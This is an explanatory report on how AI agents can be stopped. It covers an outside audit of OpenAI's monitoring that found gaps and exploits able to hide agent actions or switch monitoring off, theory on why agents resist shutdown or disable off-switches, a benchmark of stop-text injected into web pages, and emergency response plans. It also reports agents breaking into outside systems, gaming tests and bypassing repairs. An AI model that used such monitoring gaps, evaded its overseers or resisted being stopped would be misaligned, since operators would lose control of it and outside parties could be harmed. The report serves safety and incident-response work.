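All these times assume that the activity is monitored. METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher to examine OpenAI's monitoring from July 21 to August 11. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports that, counting only agents that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model, they estimated that 75% to 94% of internal traffic was eligible for monitoring. The other 6% to 25% was not, so if harmful activity were spread evenly across the traffic, up to a quarter of it would have raised no alarm, and the 30 minutes would never have started.

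Harmful activity may be concentrated in the gaps in monitoring, because an agent that wants to avoid attention could look for them. In a stress test, the researchers found an exploit that could have kept hundreds of an agent's recent actions from being monitored, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. They also found a way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents, in principle, to bypass safety restrictions and do anything the person running them could do. The news reports don't describe agents using any of these weaknesses.

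The audit covered the system as it stood on or before July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it, so the percentages may be out of date. Business Today reports that the company now monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations of its frontier models, as well as internal use of Codex. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the patches. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could redact sensitive information.

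### Should a monitor stop a job by itself?

OpenAI told members of Congress on September 2 that it was building towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe misalignment, according to *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026). By November, a monitoring system could send a stop order to Control Room without waiting for a person, depending on the details and severity of the problem. The published descriptions don't specify which alerts trigger an automatic stop.

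The main argument for human confirmation is that monitors make mistakes. CIOL notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how often it uses Control Room or how many false alerts have led to a stop. If false alarms halted a training run five times a day for half an hour each time, the run would lose about a tenth of its time. Researchers would then have a strong reason to ask for less sensitive monitors.

But people can also confirm an alarm after the job has paused. Let p be the probability that the alarm is true, h the harm a true alarm lets through while people check, and c the cost of interrupting the job for the same period. Checking first costs h if the alarm is true, and pausing first costs c if it is false. Pausing first is better when

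p × h > (1 − p) × c.

In an invented example, a training run uses 10,000 chips at $3 an hour each, so a half-hour interruption costs $15,000. If a real break-in would do $1 million of harm in that half hour, the monitor should pause the run first even if it raises 60 false alarms for every true one. If the harm would be only $100,000, pausing first makes sense with up to about six false alarms for every true one. The calculation assumes the job can resume where it left off. If the job instead crashes and loses a day's work when an engine refuses its requests, c is much larger.

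For the most serious alerts in research, an automatic pause therefore seems better than letting the agent continue during 30 minutes of checking. The case for human confirmation is stronger where an interruption harms people who depend on the service, as it might if Control Room covered public products.

Narrower automatic stops further reduce the harm from a mistake. Codex has an optional "auto-review" mode in which a second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run. It can block a risky action or ask the user to confirm it while the rest of the job continues. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each Hugging Face run tested.

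If the monitor pauses the job, people still have to decide when to resume it. OpenAI's most damaging decision of July was to restart the hacking tests on July 7, relying on a repair that agents had bypassed by early July 8. The 30-minute rule requires proof that an alarm is false before a job may continue, but OpenAI hasn't announced an equally clear standard of proof for restarting a job after a true alarm.

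## Whether an AI system will let itself be stopped

Control Room can stop a job without the model's cooperation, because the engines reject a stopped job's requests. Other methods need some cooperation, because an agent that controls its own machine could ignore a stop command, disable the program that delivers it or move its work elsewhere beforehand. Researchers call a system corrigible if it is disposed to let people correct it, including by changing it or switching it off.

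It is difficult to build an AI system that will let itself be stopped. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems suggesting that agents meeting some conditions that seem innocuous will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) cites experiments in which some leading language models interfered with shutdown.

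### An agent that is unsure what people want

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to stay switched on. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, looked for conditions under which an agent would leave its off switch alone.

In their model, the agent is considering a single action that is worth U to a human. U is positive if the action helps and negative if it does harm. The agent's only aim is to benefit the human, but it isn't sure what U is. It has three choices:

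- It can act at once and bypass the human, which is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the agent off, which is worth 0.

A human who never errs allows the action only when U is positive. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U after replacing every negative value with zero. Acting at once is worth E[U], the plain average. Since max(U, 0) is never smaller than U or 0, waiting is at least as good as the other two choices.

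In an invented example, suppose the agent believes there is a 70% chance that U is +10 and a 30% chance that it is −20. Acting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. Waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice 20% of the time. A good action then goes ahead 80% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 4 = 4.4, which is still better than acting. But if the agent is 99% sure that U is +10, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting only 7.88.

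| Agent's choice | 70% sure, human never errs | 70% sure, human errs 20% of the time | 99% sure, human errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 1 | 1 | 9.7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | 7 | 4.4 | 7.88 |

The confident agent bypasses the human because it expects to lose more from mistaken stops than it gains from correct ones. With these payoffs, an agent that is 99% sure will act if it thinks the human errs more than about 2% of the time.

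A flat 20% error rate is a simplification. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' version, the human errs mostly when little is at stake. If the human wrongly stops the +10 action 12% of the time but lets the −20 action through only 2% of the time, waiting is worth about 8.7 to the confident agent, still less than acting.

An AI agent that takes human error into account is likely to have less reason to defer to a human in an emergency. A responder with five minutes to decide will probably make more mistakes than one with a day, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) gives time pressure as one reason why people may choose at random.

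### Why uncertainty isn't enough

Bypassing a human can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. But the agent decides based on its own beliefs, and an operator most needs the switch when those beliefs are wrong. An agent that is 99% sure it is helping makes the same choice whether or not that confidence is justified.

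Designers could make the agent less certain about what people want, but only up to a point, because an agent with no idea what people want can't pick out useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that adding more uncertainty than the evidence justified made the agent less valuable to the human, and that the loss was greater when the agent had more actions to choose from.

In the game, the agent can learn what people want only from the human's decision. Outside the game, an agent may have other ways to learn this, so it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) gives two further reasons why an uncertain agent might not defer. It might not value learning at all, or it might doubt that deferring would teach it what people prefer.

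Private information causes trouble even when the human never errs, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show with an agent that helps a user delete files. The user knows whether the computer runs version 1 or version 2 of its operating system. The agent knows whether the deletion code was written for version 1 or version 2. All four combinations are equally likely:

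| | Code for version 1 | Code for version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Computer runs version 2 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks before running the code, a user on version 1 refuses, because the average of +3 and −5 is negative, while a user on version 2 agrees, and the average result is 1. If the agent instead runs version 1 code without asking and asks only about version 2 code, the average rises to 1.75. Version 1 code can do little harm, and a user on version 1, if asked, would have refused it for fear of a crash.

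If the agent could tell the user which code it had, it would have no reason to bypass them. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which giving the human more information, or letting the two exchange limited messages, made the agent defer less.

OpenAI's responders had an information gap like this on June 27, when they apparently didn't know the agents had become administrators. But the off-switch game is probably a poor model of those agents, because it assumes that the agent's only aim is to benefit the human. The July agents were trying to solve a test or fool its scoring. If being stopped would have lowered their score, being unsure what OpenAI's staff wanted would not have given them a reason to allow it.

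### Learning to avoid interruptions

An agent can also learn to avoid its off switch during training, without predicting that it will be stopped. Reinforcement learning makes actions that earn rewards more likely, and interruptions often reduce the agent's rewards. In *Interruptibility*, Yudkowsky (2017) describes one part of corrigibility as the requirement that an agent must not learn from being interrupted to avoid future interruptions.

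*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which its operator considers more important. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Ignoring the time it takes to go out, the average reward for an outdoor job is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.

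Staying indoors is a fairly harmless way to avoid interruptions, but disabling the button would earn the agent more reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) tests for this behavior in a simple simulated world. The agent has to cross a square where it has a 50% chance of being interrupted, but it can prevent this by first stepping on a button that disables the interruption mechanism. An agent that only seeks the highest reward uses the button.

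Orseau and Armstrong's remedy has two parts. The interruption has to replace the agent's choice of action, so that the robot walks back inside as if it had decided to. The learning method also has to value actions as though interruptions wouldn't happen again. Two standard methods differ on this second point:

- Q-learning values going outside by the best action available there. That is still carrying a box, so going outside keeps its value of 1 however often people interrupt the robot.
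- Sarsa values going outside by what the robot actually does next. Half the time it walks back with nothing, so the value falls to 0.5.

Q-learning moves its estimate towards r + γ × max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of action a′ in the next situation s′. Sarsa drops the maximum and uses the action that actually followed as a′. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa isn't. They repair Sarsa by updating it with an action the agent's own policy chooses instead of the one the interruption imposed.

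Developers usually train language-model agents with a different family of methods, called policy gradients, which make whole sequences of actions more or less likely depending on the reward they earn. *AI Safety Gridworlds* notes that these methods aren't safely interruptible without modification, although a simple change sometimes makes them so.

When a company stops a training run because a monitor raised an alarm, how it treats the stopped attempt affects what the model learns. If the attempt counts as a failure, the model learns to avoid whatever came before the stop. It might learn not to break into other systems, or not to write its plans where the monitor can read them. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding the stopped attempts is also likely to introduce a bias. The model would then learn from break-ins that went undetected and earned a reward, but never from the ones the monitor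 caught.

### What this leaves open for a rare emergency

Orseau and Armstrong's guarantees hold only in the long run. Their proof for Q-learning requires the agent to keep trying every action in every situation, so a pressed button can't always work while the agent is learning. Under one schedule that the proof allows, the button's chance of failing can be as high as 1 divided by the natural logarithm of the number of steps so far, which is still about 7% after a million steps. Designers can choose a lower failure rate, but not zero. Some risk of failure might be acceptable for a robot practising with boxes, but not for an emergency stop.

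Learned avoidance is also a smaller concern when stops are rare. A single emergency among a million training runs would hardly change what an agent learns, and a deployed model whose weights no longer change won't learn anything lasting from a stop. The greater danger is an agent that has never been interrupted but can work out that a stop is coming. A safely interruptible agent would have no reason to resist, because it acts as if it will never be interrupted, but the theorems don't establish this for a language model trained by other methods.

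An agent that ignores the possibility of being stopped can still cause problems when it is stopped, because it has no reason to keep its work in a state that is safe to interrupt. Orseau and Armstrong do not solve the case of scheduled interruptions, where the agent should prepare so that the stop does little damage. They think this case may need a completely different solution.

### Stopping someone else's agent with text

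Hugging Face had no way to switch off OpenAI's agents. A victim in that position can still try to stop an agent by putting text where the agent will read it. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2025) use a benchmark called KILLBENCH to test how well this works. They revised the benchmark in 2026 to cover newer models.

Lee and colleagues distinguish between internal and external kill switches. An internal kill switch changes the agent itself or the software that runs it, so it requires privileged access. An external one works through what the agent takes in, such as web pages or tool output, so anyone who controls that material can use it. Control Room doesn't fit neatly into either group, because it requires the operator's access, like an internal switch, but sits outside the model.

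KILLBENCH gives web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests worded to get around their safeguards. The agents work on copies of websites in a closed test environment, and their tasks include collecting personal data, harassing people and scanning a site for weaknesses. The second page that each agent visits contains text meant to stop it. A stop counts as a success if the agent halts on first seeing the text, before taking any harmful action. Lee and colleagues leave out agents that had already refused the request on their own.

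Of the four kinds of text tested, the most effective on average was AutoGuard, which was found by an automated search and stopped 47% of agents. A hand-written message made to look like an order from the agent's own platform stopped 46%, and a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws stopped 23%. A string of mostly meaningless characters, optimised to make a different model refuse, stopped 4%.

The averages hide large differences between models and setups. These are AutoGuard's results:

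| Model | Ordinary agent | Agent that also sees images | Agent instructed to ignore such text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | 74% | 98% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 | 83% | 91% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6 | 48% | 65% | 13% |
| Gemma4 | 22% | 26% | 1% |

The last column matters most when the attacker is deliberate, since they can add an instruction to ignore stop messages with almost no effort. Lee and colleagues also tested a version of Qwen3.5 with its safety training removed. AutoGuard stopped it 39% of the time, and the legal notice only 0.16%. They suggest that the notice works only on models that have learned to respect the law.

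These success rates are for agents that definitely see the text. A real agent might never visit the page, or its software might remove the text. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested only web agents, so small differences between the figures mean little. They measured whether agents stopped, but not whether the harm occurred.

Even the best result would leave some agents in a large group active. If all of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had read a text that stopped 98% of them, about 14 would have continued. If the text had stopped 47%, the average, about 370 would have continued.

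### The cost to harmless agents

The text also stops agents that are doing nothing wrong. GPT-5.2 completed 79% of 250 legitimate tasks when the pages were clean. It completed 0.8% with the fake platform message, 1.6% with the legal notice and 22% with AutoGuard. It completed 48% with the meaningless string, but that string stopped hardly any malicious agents.

A website owner can use these results to estimate when the text is worth using. For GPT-5.2, AutoGuard stopped about half of malicious attempts, averaged over the three setups in the table, and cut legitimate success by about 57 percentage points. If one visiting agent in 1,000 is malicious (an invented figure), the text spoils more than 1,100 legitimate tasks for each malicious one it stops. That might be acceptable on a page that exports a whole customer database, but not on one that lists opening hours. Lee and colleagues suggest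 limiting the text to sensitive pages such as account settings and payments.

The text may become less effective as agents become more secure. AutoGuard and the fake platform message work like prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent reads. Developers have good reason to make their agents ignore such instructions, since thieves can use them too. An agent that resists hijacking through web pages will probably also ignore an instruction to stop placed on one.

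Lee and colleagues regard the text as a stopgap. They would prefer an authenticated channel where websites could tell agents what they may do, and agents would have to comply. That might work well for agents whose operators follow the rules, but a malicious operator could build an agent that ignores the channel.

For a victim under attack, blocking the agent's access and replacing stolen credentials are more dependable than the text, since neither relies on how the agent interprets a message. But an agent that reads the text might abandon its task altogether, whereas one that loses access to a single site can continue elsewhere. The text can be worth trying alongside other measures, as long as nobody delays those measures to see whether it works.

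### Where to put the stop

The confident agent in the off-switch game bypasses the human because the game allows it to. If the operator removes that option, the agent can only wait, which is worth 7.88, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It will then wait, however confident it is, so the operator doesn't have to make it uncertain or know its objective.

The operator should put the stop in a layer that the agent can't reach or change, as OpenAI did with Control Room. The agent shouldn't hold credentials for the stop mechanism or be able to run code on the machines that enforce it. Before relying on the mechanism, the operator should have people or other agents attack it.

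Making the agent wait for approval before every action would reduce the value of its work. In the example, if the agent's 99% confidence is justified, waiting lowers the average outcome by 1.82 because the human makes mistakes. Waiting becomes worthwhile when the possible harm is large. If the bad outcome were −1,000 instead of −20, acting at once would be worth −0.1 on average and waiting 5.92. An operator could therefore require approval only for the few actions that might do severe harm, while keeping the ability to stop any action.

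Even if an agent can't interfere with the shutdown mechanism, it could still prepare for a shutdown while it is running, so the operator should also limit its network access and credentials and enforce those limits from outside the agent.

Corrigibility is still useful when the operator can cut off an agent's model output without its cooperation. A cooperative agent can finish writing a file, release shared resources and list the programs it has started, which makes recovery easier. The operator can ask it to do this and cut it off a few seconds later, whether or not it has complied. If the agent may be working against the operator, the operator should cut it off without asking, because the request would give it time to act.

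## Emergency plans written in advance, from 2023 to October 2026

A kill switch that an agent can't reach still needs someone with permission to use it. A company can decide in an emergency plan who that is, what to stop first and what to check before restarting. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out such a plan for companies that offer AI models to customers. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) came out on October 16 and deals mainly with agents that overstep their instructions during training or testing. NIST sets US technical standards, and CISA is the federal cybersecurity agency. "Super intelligence" is the term federal documents now use for AI.

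### Five ways to restrict a model

O'Brien and colleagues sort the possible measures into five kinds, which a company can combine. The last column applies them to the online shop's refund agent.

| Measure | Example from O'Brien and colleagues | For the refund agent (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular users or groups | Refuse refunds to new accounts |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of outputs per hour | Cap refunds at $200 a minute |
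| Restrict abilities | Filter outputs or limit how much text the model can take in | Remove the refund tool |
| Restrict uses | Prohibit high-stakes applications | Allow only questions about deliveries |
| Shut down | Remove the model from the market or destroy it | Switch the agent off |

A cap already in force limits the harm before anyone notices a problem. A standing cap of $200 a minute would have cut the refund agent's two-hour loss from $240,000 to at most $24,000. Honest customers wouldn't notice the cap if their refunds normally stayed well below it.

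The work has four stages, which O'Brien and colleagues adapted from cybersecurity. In preparation, the company identifies threats, decides what should trigger a restriction, builds the tools and chooses the decision-makers. During monitoring, it collects data on the model's behaviour and passes worrying cases to the decision-makers. In execution, it decides what to do, restricts the model and informs regulators and customers. During recovery, it repairs the model, restores service and updates the plan with what it has learned.

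In their worked example, a company lets customers send more requests per hour, which makes agents built on its model far more useful. Journalists then discover that opposition forces are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government, and other agents turn out to be searching for trade secrets about computer chips. The manager of the company's security team brings in the chief information security officer and arranges an emergency meeting. The team has a playbook for this kind of misuse and restores the old hourly limit. It exempts safety-critical customers that the company approved in advance, such as emergency services, and helps other customers find a fallback.

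Restoring an old limit is fairly safe because the company has run the model that way before. The exemptions work only if the list already exists, and Anthropic had no such list of its American customers in June 2026. Any harmful agent running under an exempt account also keeps its full speed.

The plan's main weakness is that it is slow. A meeting is reasonable for a propaganda campaign that has been running for weeks, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were sharing its credentials 26 minutes after its server first leaked its settings. O'Brien and colleagues list the speed at which automated systems can fail as a challenge, but their example doesn't address it.

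### Shutdown and the temptation to wait

O'Brien and colleagues put removing a model from the market and destroying it in the same category, but the two are very different in an emergency. A company can reverse a withdrawal, but if it destroys the model, it loses evidence it may need to understand what happened. In the first minutes, cutting off access stops the operator's copies just as well as destroying them, so the company can leave destruction until later.

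Customers may come to depend on a model, which makes restricting it harder. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend arranging fallbacks beforehand and including the right to restrict access in customers' contracts. They also warn that a company that restricts its own model risks damaging its reputation, losing revenue and possibly facing legal trouble, while a less careful competitor keeps selling.

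This can lead a company to wait when it should act. Suppose, using invented figures, that an alarm has a 10% chance of being true, and that a true alarm means $10 million of harm, of which the company would bear $1 million. Pausing costs the company $500,000. The company's own expected loss from carrying on is only $100,000, so it waits. But the total expected harm is $1 million, which is more than the cost of pausing, so it should pause.

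Choosing a trigger in advance helps because no particular sale is at stake yet. Managers still have an incentive to argue on the day that the trigger hasn't quite been met. A shared industry standard, which O'Brien and colleagues also recommend, would make that argument harder and reduce the advantage of a competitor that keeps its system running.

### What the ten US practices ask for

The US agencies divide their ten practices among five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. They define a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without instruction and that compromises the limits its operator set. The definition does not require harm outside the company, so OpenAI already had a control incident on June 27, when responders found agents moving through its network. The agencies also define near-misses, so that companies can learn from events that could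 easily have become incidents.

The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit weaknesses. They therefore recommend building ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly, and having both people and AI systems attack these controls before operators rely on them. They restrict AI attackers to tests where straying out of scope couldn't harm critical systems. This is sensible because an AI system told to break a control may attack something else on the way, as the July agents did. The agencies also recommend drills that cover detection, response, recovery and reporting.

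According to a lawyers' summary in the National Law Review, monitoring should cover the model, the software around it, the machine and the network. Operators should also plant "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area. A fake password could serve as one. An agent has no legitimate reason to use it, so an alarm from the decoy is much more likely to be true than one about unusual traffic. An operator can therefore more safely let the decoy alarm trigger an automatic stop.

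The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering as well as for unintended activity. An operator could meet this by making the monitoring fail closed, so that an agent stops whenever its monitoring does. With that design, switching off monitoring for new agents, which METR and Redwood found possible at OpenAI, would have kept those agents from starting. As with Control Room, a monitor crash would interrupt legitimate work, so the operator would probably want a backup monitor.

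The agencies ask companies to start or resume training runs, tests and deployments only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. That seems right for a restart, when there is time to think, but the responder on duty needs to be able to order a stop alone. The practices partly meet this need by recommending a policy with planned responses to defined scenarios and software to enforce them automatically.

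### The first minutes under each plan

| | *Deployment corrections* | The ten US practices |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what acts first | A security team escalates to a senior officer | Software shuts down the affected run |
| What the operator restricts | The users, features or uses that cause the problem | The affected run and similar agents |
| What comes next | Notices and fallbacks for customers | Saving evidence, revoking credentials and closing hidden routes |
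| What precedes a full return | Repair and a review of the incident | Tests of containment and approval by senior leadership |

The US practices have better first steps for dealing with an agent that is breaking into other systems. Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Pausing similar agents also helps because they may share the fault or, like the agents that attacked Hugging Face, be working together.

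It is difficult to decide how many agents count as similar. At OpenAI in July, pausing only the agents that had visibly used the message board would have missed any that had read it unnoticed. Pausing the whole batch would have been safer and, because the test was internal, would have caused little disruption. In a public product, pausing agents that broadly could cut off thousands of businesses because of one customer's agent.

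The 2023 plan does better there because it calls for a restriction that keeps the service working for most customers and gives the rest an alternative. An operator of a public product could combine the two plans by letting software pause the suspect agents immediately, then having people decide within minutes whether to restrict a whole feature or model.

Neither plan can rely on disconnecting a single machine. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from the same workshop that an agent with access to several connected services may keep acting after responders isolate one host. Participants suggested organising containment around what an agent has permission to do. For the refund agent, that means starting with its access to payments, then looking at the server it runs on.

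### Saving evidence and proving containment

The US agencies want operators to preserve what an investigation will need, including model weights, checkpoints, the agents' working environments and network logs. A responder in a hurry might wipe a machine that an agent has taken over and destroy some of this evidence. The agencies also want records of actions that safeguards rejected, because they show what an agent tried to do.

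Investigators need these records partly because they often can't reproduce the incident. Workshop participants noted that an AI system may behave differently when run again under similar conditions. The practices also recommend that people verify the key facts and that any AI system used for cross-checking come from a different model family. A closely related model could share the original model's blind spots.

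The lawyers in the National Law Review note that preserving evidence can conflict with a company's schedules for deleting old data or with privacy rules that limit what it keeps, and they advise settling such conflicts before an incident. Collecting evidence also shouldn't delay stopping the system. Control Room's method of cutting off model output helps because it leaves the job's files and programs in place for investigators to copy.

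Before restarting, operators should rebuild from versions they have verified, fix or report the flaws the agent used, and check that the monitors, network restrictions and shutdown mechanism all work. They should also confirm that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did.

OpenAI would have struggled to meet this standard in its July 7 restart. A full replay would have shown whether monitors detected agents leaving messages for each other, but it would have tested only the route the agents had already used. An operator should therefore combine a replay with new attacks on the repaired system by people or other agents.

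For incidents during training, the agencies add that the recovery shouldn't reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect next time. Orseau and Armstrong raised the same difficulty about interrupted training, and the lawyers' summary includes no method for avoiding it.

### Who the US practices leave out

The ten practices are voluntary, but the lawyers predict that courts and customers will use them as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. CISA says the practices are meant particularly for agents that companies haven't released, including those running with reduced safeguards. The agencies add that they may also apply to organisations that deploy agents.

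The chief operating officer of the cloud-security company Mitiga argues in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this focus leaves victims exposed. According to the article, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorised agent actions between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or testing an agent at the time. Mitiga works in incident response and has an interest in stressing the danger, but Hugging Face is a clear example of the problem.

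Some victims waited a long time for a warning. OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after its agents' breach there, and Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Organisations often keep logs for 90 days, so a victim could learn of an attack after deleting the evidence. The practices tell operators to notify affected parties and share timelines with them, which helps with late notification, but only after the operator has noticed the attack.

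The article also objects that the definition of a control incident excludes agents hijacked by prompt injection. The exclusion makes sense for classifying incidents afterwards, since a hijacked agent is following an attacker's instructions. But a responder in the first minute usually can't tell whether an agent has been hijacked, and the agent needs to be stopped either way, so a company that runs agents should apply the shutdown practices to both kinds of incident.

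The guidance also has gaps on credentials, according to the article. The layers that the agencies name for monitoring omit the identities and access tokens through which a deployed agent acts, and the practices tell operators to revoke only credentials that they control. The second limit is unavoidable, because OpenAI could not replace Hugging Face's passwords. Potential victims therefore need a plan too, so that they can revoke an outside agent's access themselves and consult logs that the agent didn't write.

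*CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that in December CISA urged defenders to adopt tighter access controls and advance authorization, having seen intrusions across government and critical infrastructure. Advance authorization presumably means giving responders permission, before an attack starts, to disconnect systems. This would shorten decision time, and Hugging Face's weekend alerts and OpenAI's July response suggest that doing so is worthwhile on both sides of an attack.

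### What large developers have published and rehearsed

In August 2026 Guidelight AI Standards, a non-profit founded by former OpenAI employees Steven Adler and Page Hedley, compared the safety practices of five large AI developers. Using only public material, it assessed six priority practices from its own standard for controlling AI systems (Assodigitale's *Studio*, 2026, summarising TechCrunch's reporting). The practices include logging and monitoring, pausing after a rise in flagged behaviour, and outside review.

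One of them is a containment plan. According to Inc. Russia, Guidelight uses the term for a protocol prepared in advance that states which access the company will revoke, who may keep working with the model and on what terms, and when the company must shut the system down completely. The table lists the overall grades from La Nación's *De OpenAI a Meta* beside the results reported for containment.

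| Developer | Overall grade | Containment plan |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | C+ | Highest score, 3 out of 5 |
| Anthropic | C+ | Joint lowest |
| Google | D+ | Not reported |
| xAI | D− | Not reported |
| Meta | F | Joint lowest |

Anthropic could tie for first overall and come last on containment because the overall grade covers all six practices. OpenAI earned its 3 largely because it had paused work after safety incidents and described steps it would take before resuming, though Guidelight found no formal public plan for future incidents. Under this scoring, a company that has had no serious incident has fewer chances to show that it can stop its models.

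The scores measure what outsiders can verify, and Guidelight doesn't claim that a company without a published plan lacks an internal one. Anthropic, for instance, scored low but withdrew Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. OpenAI told TechCrunch that it has, and has used, a process for restricting permissions, suspending work or taking a model offline. Google said the report didn't capture all its safety measures but didn't say whether it has an unpublished containment plan. Meta declined to say whether it has one.

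Companies have a legal reason not to publish detailed emergency plans. Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, told reporters that a company could face false advertising claims if it publishes very specific commitments and then breaks them. State laws are beginning to require some disclosure regardless. A company could publish who has authority to stop a model and how often it tests the shutdown procedure without revealing technical details that would help an attacker.

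CISA has rehearsed security incidents involving AI in two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary emergency. The second tested a draft playbook for sharing information between companies and government, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Cisco took part in one of the exercises and lists OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and the FBI among the other participants. In-Q-Tel (2026), which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute tabletop exercise about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting.

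An hour of discussion can reveal that two departments each expect the other to order the stop, but someone has to run the stop command on the real system to find out whether it works. Knight Capital never did this with its router.

### A live drill for the refund agent

Saul (2026), who manages a team that helps Amazon's cloud customers respond to incidents, advises building a decision tree for each AI system before anything goes wrong. The tree should show what the operator can isolate without breaking the service and what doing nothing would cost. In the earlier examples of the online shop, holding refunds for a night costs $3,000, stopping the agent costs $30,000, and doing nothing costs $2,000 a minute if the alarm is true.

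The shop writes down who may order each action. All the arrangements and figures in this drill are invented.

| Action | Who may order it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Hold refunds while the agent keeps answering | The refund alarm, or anyone on duty | Revoke the agent's keys at the payment provider |
| Stop the agent | The on-call engineer alone | Shut down its servers |
| Restart either one | The heads of finance and engineering together | Staff handle refunds by hand |

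If the engineer doesn't answer a page within five minutes, software stops the agent. The hold command is a setting in the shop's payment software, and the agent has no credentials to change it. The engineer can revoke payment keys from a separate account that the agent can't reach either.

One quiet night, an organiser sets up a copy of the agent to send 40 false $50 refunds a minute to accounts the shop owns. The engineer knows a drill will happen this month but not when.

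| Minute | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 | The false refunds begin |
| 10 | The alarm on total refunds sounds, orders the hold and pages the engineer |
| 11 | The shop's dashboard shows that refunds are on hold |
| 13 | Twenty false refunds go out anyway |
| 14 | The engineer answers and sees them in the payment provider's records |
| 16 | The engineer stops the agent and revokes every payment key it could have used |
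| 18 | The payment provider refuses another batch of 20 |
| 20 | The engineer copies the logs and the state of the agent's server |
| 24 | The provider's records show a second refused batch, and the engineer declares the stop complete |

The drill showed that when the hold rejects a refund, an old program treats the rejection as a temporary error and tries again with a different key. It sends up to 20 refunds every five minutes. Stopping the agent wouldn't have been enough, because 180 rejected refunds, worth $9,000, were already waiting in that program by minute 16.

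The dashboard was wrong from minute 11, so the engineer was right to check the payment provider's records. The two refused batches are better evidence that the stop worked than a screen showing no activity. If the engineer had looked for only a minute or two after the stop, the lack of activity might have meant that the next batch wasn't due. A check has to last longer than the longest gap between automatic retries.

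In a real emergency with these times, the shop would have lost $22,000 before the hold and $1,000 in the batch at minute 13, for a total of $23,000. If it had started at one in the morning and the engineer had trusted the dashboard until six, the retries alone would have cost $58,000.

While the agent is off, customers see a form for refund requests, which staff will answer in the morning. The organiser checks that the form works, because an untested fallback could fail at the same time as the agent. The engineer also exports the payment provider's records to keep a copy after the provider's retention period ends.

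Before restarting, the shop changes the old program so that the hold applies to it, then replays the false refunds. It also tries new false refunds, including some sent through another key, in case the repair covers only the route that failed. The organiser removes the test accounts and confirms that no test data remains, since Knight once lost millions to data left over from a recovery test. The heads of finance and engineering approve the restart only after these checks.

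Stopping the agent for half an hour costs about $3,000 at the average overnight rate, while only putting refunds on hold for that time costs about $300. The shop could therefore test the hold every month for $3,600 a year and the full stop once a year for another $3,000. It should repeat both tests after any change to the payment software, because a new program might retry refunds too.

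## Government power to order a shutdown and the AI Kill Switch Act

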